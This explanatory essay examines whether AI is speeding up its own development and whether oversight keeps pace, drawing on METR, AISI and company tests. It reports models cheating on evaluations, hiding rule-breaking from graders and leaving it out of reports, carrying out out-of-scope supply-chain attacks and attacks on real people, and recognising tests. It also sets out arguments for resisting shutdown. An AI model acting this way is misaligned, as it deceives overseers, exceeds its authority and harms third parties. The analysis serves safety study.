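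Cheating is a bigger problem. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's usual rule of counting such attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR trusted none of these figures, and used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

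The 50% success rate also flatters the models. A worker who failed half of all assignments would not keep the job for long. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR's curve relates success to the logarithm of human time. One can write such a curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%. Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for Mythos Preview at 80%, which would fit a k of 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. That last figure is an illustration, since METR has too few short tasks to measure reliability at 99%. How much unreliability matters depends on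 the work. A bank cannot tolerate many wrong payments, but a researcher can run an experiment ten times and keep the version that worked.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores every answer, that agents rarely have to deal with anyone else, and that mistakes have few consequences. He also thinks the human completion times come from too small and unrepresentative a group. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger anyone. METR concedes much of this. Its human testers are new to each project, and the agents it tests do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

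Witkin's conclusion still goes too far. If tidy tasks made every model's horizon ten times too long, the doubling time would be the same. METR also found exponential growth in other areas, though from very different starting points. The objection is stronger if progress is faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and it is much easier to score a program or a proof than a choice of research topic.

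METR's newest results support this. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on capabilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

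After the Mythos result, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* observed that firms outside the laboratories have been slow to hand over work that models can apparently do. They have some reason for caution, since Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how customers use Claude, found that the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Slow adoption delays the effects on jobs and prices, but it would delay AI research much less, because the companies that build the models can use them first.

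### The idea of an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AI, describes Good's thesis as the claim that this process could continue until machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. The term "intelligence explosion" now refers to a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

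AI development can become recursive without any program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research organisation made up of agents, people, automatic tests and computers. Its work counts as recursive if the improvements from one round make it better at producing improvements in the next. AI could do a growing share of the work without this happening. For instance, if a model writes all the code for a better translation system, the new system may be no better at research than the old one.

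People often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI speeding up its own development. A July note from METR (2026) collects the definitions. Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, and in that sense it is already happening. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a useful intermediate test. Each system in a sequence must help build the next, and the next must either need less work for a similar gain or get a bigger gain from the same resources.

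Exponential growth on its own is not an explosion. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the saver never suddenly becomes rich. The distinction is fair, but it offers little comfort at the current pace. An account that grew eightfold every year would turn $1,000 into more than $500,000 in three years with no increase in its growth rate. People could therefore fall behind AI even without an explosion.

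### A simple model

Yudkowsky thinks the central issue is the return on reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it applies its improved intelligence to research. Better AI does more research, but each discovery tends to be harder to make than the last, so the return depends on which effect is stronger. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort was rising across many industries and products while each unit of effort yielded less.

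A small model shows what is at stake. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the research that a fixed number of computers can do in a day. Suppose that AI does all the research. Let b measure how fast ideas get harder to find, so that each time A doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 2^b times as much research as before. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − b)

where c is a constant that sets the starting pace. When A doubles, AI does twice as much research but needs 2^b times as much for the same percentage gain. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(b − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

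| b | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | about 1.19 times | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |

A modest change in b can make the difference between an explosion and a gradual slowdown. With b at 0.8, doubling times shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That is physically impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, and the important question is how much better AI has become by then.

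Even if b is above 1, an acceleration that eventually fades could still leave people with systems far beyond anything they know how to supervise. Suppose that research effort jumps tenfold when AI takes over from people. Progress at first runs ten times as fast. If b is 1.25, progress then slows with every doubling of A, but it takes about 13 doublings to return to its old pace, and by then A has grown 10,000-fold.

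The model makes several strong assumptions. It treats AI software as one quantity, but an AI system may be excellent at code and poor at judgement. It keeps b constant, although ideas might become much harder to find after the easy gains are gone. It also assumes that AI does all the research. Its weakest assumption is probably that research output rises in step with A.

### What could break the loop

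AI researchers have to test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power and time. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude wrote code so quickly that human reviewers became the bottleneck.

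If doubling A increases useful research only by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because the supply of computers for experiments is fixed and many agents working at once duplicate each other's efforts, then the length of each doubling changes by a factor of 2^(b − 0.6). With b still at 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down instead of speeding up, even though ideas are no harder to find. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell made the related argument that limits on how far researchers can divide work into parallel parts could delay an explosion even after AI had automated all the research.

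None of these limits is fixed. Companies are buying more computers, AI may learn to choose better experiments, and better software lets the same computers run more of them. METR's July note reviews the possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and slow experiments, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. AI may also get better only at the narrow skills that tests of AI research measure, without becoming much more useful elsewhere. The note concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

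*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), is the most careful attempt to measure the loop. They break it into links, such as the effect of better models on how quickly researchers find better training methods. For each link they estimate an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the feedback. With the data available in September, they found that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and two of them describe the estimates in METR's note as very loose. The most important link, how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better methods, is also the most uncertain.

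### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI does much of their development work. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code. By Anthropic's own index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

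Both companies gain from appearing to be ahead, and these figures measure activity more than results. A model that writes 80% of the code may make a smaller share of the decisions about what to write. The index also depends on what counts as leading a piece of research, which Anthropic used its own models to judge.

Employees' impressions are even weaker evidence. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a similar survey, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. But a twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the rest, all the work together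 would go about twice as fast (Amdahl's law).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal test results, including those of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small technology blog, adds that METR took no payment.

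METR was confident that the company had not accelerated by increasing its training compute more quickly. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sound reason if the details are as useful as he suggests. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence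 had more than one plausible interpretation.

The dispute is partly about a threshold Anthropic set for itself, at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before crossing it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own development more closely. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and remarked that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it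 plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters for the company's promises, but hardly matters for judging whether an explosion has begun. In the simple model, each doubling during an explosion would take less time than the last. Companies could instead get a single step up to a faster steady pace just by handing their coding to AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites two earlier estimates of the speed-up, of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The rise from those estimates to 1.9 might be the start of an explosion, but the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own figure.

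Even the doubling may be an overestimate. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, making the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. That is compatible with METR's finding about training, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

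Naam's main criticism is that AI does less well on real research tasks than estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's chart suggest. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's because he allowed for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The estimates are still 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR used newcomers to set the human times, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full tenfold difference, the estimates would be three to four times as long as Naam's figures. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's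 chart implied.

These data can understate progress, because people tend to give a new model harder and vaguer work as they come to trust it, so the success rate on real tasks can stay flat while the model improves. But they agree with a test that METR ran earlier in 2026 on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and that each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and the best gained only about 1% to 1.5%. That equals two to three working days for one person, in a field where most of the effort goes into ideas that fail. The models were older than those in METR's November report, so today's might do better.

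METR and Naam may both be largely right. AI can double the pace of research even if it succeeds only at short tasks, as long as people choose the tasks, check the results quickly and discard the failures. This fits McCandlish's summary of the report, in which he says METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If so, human judgement still limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. More agents and faster coding would bring smaller and smaller gains until models learned to judge which ideas are worth trying, and the November tests suggest that they still do this badly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but most of the evidence that would let others judge how soon is redacted.

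## Why might a more capable system be harder to control?

Rapid progress endangers human control only if more capable systems also act in ways their developers did not intend and become harder to stop. There are two main arguments that this will happen as AI improves. The older one is based on what any system with a goal would have reason to do, and the newer one on how companies train agents today.

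### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the older argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further with it if it keeps running, prevents others from changing the goal, and gains money, computing power or other resources. Philosophers call these aims instrumental goals, and nobody has to program them in, because they are useful for nearly any final goal. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), adding that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine built to make as many paper clips as possible, which has a reason to turn everything within reach into paper clips. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because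 it couldn't fetch coffee afterward.

A more capable agent can have more reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a job, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it finishes 90% of the time. If it tries to disable the switch and fails, the operators shut it down at once, so trying is worthwhile only if the attempt would work more than 90% of the time. An agent that would succeed half the time does best to leave the switch alone, while one that would succeed 95% of the time does best to try to disable it. Both agents have the same goal, so good behaviour from weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

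The calculation depends on the agent caring only about the job. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. If it acts without asking, it gains her 2 points on average. If it lets her stop it whenever the action is bad, the average rises to 6, so the robot has a reason to keep the off switch working. But if she is right less than 60% of the time about whether to stop it, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. A system that knows far more than its owner might correctly conclude that she is often wrong. Frontier models also don't contain an explicit estimate of what their owners want, so developers can't simply add the uncertainty.

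"Almost any goal" is also too strong. An agent that has to translate a letter by noon would gain almost nothing from a second data centre and would lose time trying to get one. The argument applies best to long, open-ended jobs, where interruptions are likely and extra resources keep helping. Developers are making agents that can do longer and longer jobs, so the argument has become more relevant since 2008. But it still describes an ideal planner, and nobody has shown that today's models are much like one.

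### How training can reward breaking a rule

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI board's safety committee in September, points out in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. In theory, this could lead even agents that aren't ideal planners to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He thinks the incidents of 2026 suggest that this risk is more than theoretical.

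Suppose an agent has to fill in 100 missing addresses in a customer database and earns one point for each correct address. A rule forbids it from opening the payroll files, which contain some of the addresses. Without those files, it can find only 80. The grader, which may be a program or another model, deducts 50 points whenever it detects that the agent broke the rule. It always detects a violation if the agent admits it, but otherwise only 20% of the time.

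| What the agent does | Addresses found | Chance of the penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | 80 | 0% | 80 |
| Breaks the rule and says so in its report | 100 | 100% | 50 |
| Breaks the rule and leaves it out of its report | 100 | 20% | 90 |

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores highest. If the agent happens to try all three behaviours during training, it will gradually do more of the hidden rule-breaking, although nobody asked it to deceive anyone. The penalty makes the agent less honest, because without it, open and hidden rule-breaking would both score 100 and the agent would gain nothing by leaving the rule-breaking out of the report.

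The developers can correct this by raising the penalty to 150 points. Hidden rule-breaking then scores 70 on average, which is less than the agent scores by keeping the rule. In general, keeping the rule scores higher whenever the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than the 20 points the agent gains by breaking it. But a more capable agent may be harder to catch. If the grader notices only 10% of hidden breaches, rule-breaking scores 85 even with the larger penalty, which is again more than keeping the rule. A more capable agent may also find ways of breaking rules that its developers never thought to penalise.

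Even if the grader catches every breach and the agent stops opening the payroll files, the agent may have learned to follow the rule only when something is checking. An agent that had learned to follow the rule all the time would earn the same score in training, so developers cannot tell from the score which habit they have produced. They find out only when the agent works somewhere with weaker checks.

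None of this shows how often such habits arise in practice. Honest work usually scores well, and developers also train models on examples of good conduct. Before an agent that skips a rule about payroll files would resist human control, it would have to generalise from many tasks to a broader aim, such as scoring well by any means, and then pursue that aim where the stakes are much higher. Anthropic's review of its own models' cybersecurity incidents found a milder fault, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task", which looks much more like the behaviour of the agent in the table than that of Bostrom's paper-clip machine.

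Christiano's gravest conclusion also depends on an intelligence explosion that produces superintelligent systems before anyone has learned to align them. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these figures are his own beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. They could not be derived from the argument about reward alone.

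### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's models will ever be capable enough for any of this to matter. A language model writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. In talks, LeCun has argued that its mistakes must accumulate. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, and the model can never recover, then the chance that an answer of n steps is correct is

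(1 − e)^n

If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, an answer of 1,000 steps is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps almost never is. LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that without this knowledge a model cannot predict the results of its actions well enough to plan.

The formula holds only if the model never recovers from an error, but agents often do. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. If mistakes accumulated as the formula implies, METR's time horizons could hardly have grown from four minutes to twelve hours in three years. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, since METR's tasks take place on computers. But much of modern life depends on computers, and a system that couldn't do simple physical tasks might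 still be very hard to remove from a network. If LeCun is right, the most serious loss of control is further away than Christiano thinks, but narrower kinds remain possible.

LeCun also holds that a machine will have only the drives that engineers build into it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would predict the consequences of its actions and choose those with the lowest cost, with its basic drives fixed by its designers. He is right that intelligence does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But Omohundro's argument requires only that a system have a goal that power would help it achieve, and the agent with the database learned to hide things although nobody built in a drive to hide. The designers of LeCun's system would also have to specify its costs, and if they overlooked something, the system could lower its cost in a way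 they never intended, just as the agent raised its score.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did. By "normal" they mean that people can manage AI as they have managed other powerful tools, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They disagree with people like Christiano mostly about what happens after a model becomes more capable.

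Narayanan and Kapoor argue first that intelligence is not power. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they think human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* locates the dispute in one of that essay's diagrams. People who fear superintelligence think greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor see gaining power as a separate step that laws, incentives and institutions can block.

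This is a good reply to the claim that a clever enough machine would automatically rule the world. It works less well for computer security, where being able to find a flaw in a system is nearly the same as having access to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with this skill can gain access that nobody gave it. Access to computers is still far from control of a society, but capability leads to power more directly than the prison comparison suggests.

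Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. A review on the law site Jotwell illustrates this with a legal research tool. Training a new language model is an invention, building the tool is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is what they call diffusion. Diffusion depends on habits, contracts and regulation, so it may take far longer than invention. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products and notes that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful.

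Slow diffusion would give schools and courts time to adapt, but it gives much less protection against a model that escapes during development, before it has any customers. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test at that stage. Slow diffusion would also do little to delay research inside the AI companies. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that gradual effects don't show that a technology is like earlier ones, still less that people can control it by ordinary means.

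Their case is strongest on those ordinary means. The same summary lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-outs, mathematical proofs that software works as specified, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its job requires. None of these depends on the system being well aligned. In the database example, the company could have kept the payroll files on another computer. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial, similarly attributes the year's incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix. OpenAI later followed this approach when it cut its most capable models off from the internet before resuming their training.

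Ordinary engineering can make an agent safe by denying it internet access and permissions, but such an agent is not much use, so companies have a commercial reason to grant more access as agents improve. With each new permission, safety depends more on how the agent behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns that sandboxing and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

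*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which people lose control of AI within a few years. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, from the opposing camp, published a statement of common ground with some of its authors. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI able to match people at nearly all work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon such AI will arrive and whether the usual safeguards will hold until then.

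### Does misbehaviour grow with capability?

Newer models should break fewer rules than older ones if training for helpfulness works, but at least some kinds of rule-breaking should become more common or more serious if the argument from reward is right. The 2026 tests partly support both predictions.

The most worrying comparison comes from AISI, which gave three OpenAI models a simulated security exercise with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. AISI checked whether the models would go beyond the scope of the exercise by carrying out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra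 still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out what was in scope.

These figures mix willingness with ability. A model that tries to attack and fails scores the same as one that never tries, so GPT-5.5 may owe part of its clean record to a lack of skill. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models. Astra behaved better in one respect, because it often asked for permission first and the earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person.

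Anthropic's tests avoid part of this problem because they count attempts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company replayed an episode from July in which its model Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Each replay started from the same point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. The comparison may be a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the record was of its own earlier work and it may have been more likely than the others to continue a plan it had made.

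A model can evidently recognize that an action is wrong and still take it, which counts against the hope that more capable models will behave better because they understand better what people want. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI researchers changed Mythos 5's notes to say that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and its rate of attack did not fall. When they asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model said it would, and then went ahead. AISI also found that Mythos 5 reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion more often than Anthropic's less capable models did.

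OpenAI, however, says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data in realistic office settings. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of runs and Astra never did, even without the usual safeguards, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. A defender of training can fairly say that OpenAI discovered a serious failure in July and by September had a model that did not repeat it.

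AISI's study of cheating, published in July, shows no clear trend as models advance. It counted as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model took to complete a security task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, while Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The rate changed little between the two GPT models. All five models in the study cheated at least sometimes and often failed to admit it afterwards.

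Astra can look much better than Sol in one test and much worse in another because training mostly removes the failures that developers already know about. OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face incident when it tested Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for praising Astra's restraint while leaving out the independent findings of attacks. AISI thinks that earlier incidents are a useful guide to what to test, but that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and unsolved problem. Astra's mixed results fit the argument from reward, in which an agent drops the breaches its grader catches and keeps those the grader misses. But they don't prove it, because the tests differ in many other ways.

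AI models do not automatically improve from one version to the next. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released at the start of the month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. The database example would lead one to expect both faults, but OpenAI found them before release and called off the launch because of them, so in this case the company's checks worked.

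In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from the model's system card, the safety report that comes with a new release. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but even after extra work it was worse at one part of honest reporting. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles, though not necessarily on purpose. Zvi thinks equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, the same tests become more misleading and keeping the models safe gets harder.

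### What a rate in an artificial test can show

AISI designed the exercise to bring out a particular failure and switched off filters that are there to block such attacks. The 29.2% rate therefore shows that Astra can attack outsiders, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Comparing Astra with Sol under the same conditions is more informative than looking at either figure on its own.

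A score of 0% needs to be interpreted with as much care. If a model passes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate in that test could still be as high as 3%, by the usual statistical standard. The result is also weak evidence about how the model would do on a different task. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the launch to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Small failure rates can also matter a great deal when a system is widely used. If agents did a million tasks a day and overstepped their authority in one out of 10,000, there would be 100 cases every day, though most would probably be trivial.

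Some tests are too poorly designed to support even a comparison. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which AISI criticised research on whether models secretly work against their developers. Many of the studies relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions, which are runs that differ only in the factor being studied. If a model misbehaves after reading a threatening message, researchers need to know whether it also misbehaves after reading a neutral one. AISI's experiment with the edited notes is better evidence because the researchers changed what Mythos 5 knew about its target and checked whether that changed how often it attacked.

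Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, and it can distort a result in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results, although it thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it persuaded itself that real targets were simulated. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, so the same alignment score is weaker evidence of good behaviour in the newer model.

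## Is human oversight improving as fast as the systems?

People who oversee AI have better tools than they did two years ago, and AI supplies some of the best. The tools have improved fastest for faults that people can already measure, such as a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They have improved more slowly for long or unfamiliar work that people struggle to judge, where a loss of control would be hardest to notice. One of the most useful methods, reading the text a model writes while it works on a problem, became less reliable in 2026.

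### People checking the work

The oldest kind of oversight is for a person to check a system's work before anyone relies on it. Programmers at software companies have long submitted each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads, asks questions about, and approves or rejects. The same routine works for code that AI writes, but a person still needs time to read each change.

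*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

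| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People coped by reading less closely. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number without human review probably grew about ninefold.

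The code did not obviously get worse. Engineers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by a burst of bug fixes in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Engineers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, and a rare but serious fault would hardly affect the averages. The study therefore shows that human attention is spread more thinly as output grows, but not that anyone came to harm.

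One remedy is to save people's attention for the decisions that matter most. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that checking each change has to take less effort as changes multiply, or busy people will skip the checks. Machines would do the routine checking, and people would decide only on changes to the design or to the rules for how parts of a system interact. This works as long as somebody can tell in advance which changes are important. The agent that opened the payroll files to fill in missing addresses would have submitted its work as a routine update.

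### Tests before release

Developers also test models before releasing them, but evaluation awareness makes those tests harder to trust. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise a test. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

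The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. But models also bring it up unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested 20% of the time early in training and 80% of the time later. They also cite a finding by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for signs of deception, that reinforcement learning meant only to make OpenAI's o3 more capable also led it to reason about how the tests worked. Developers can therefore produce evaluation awareness without intending to.

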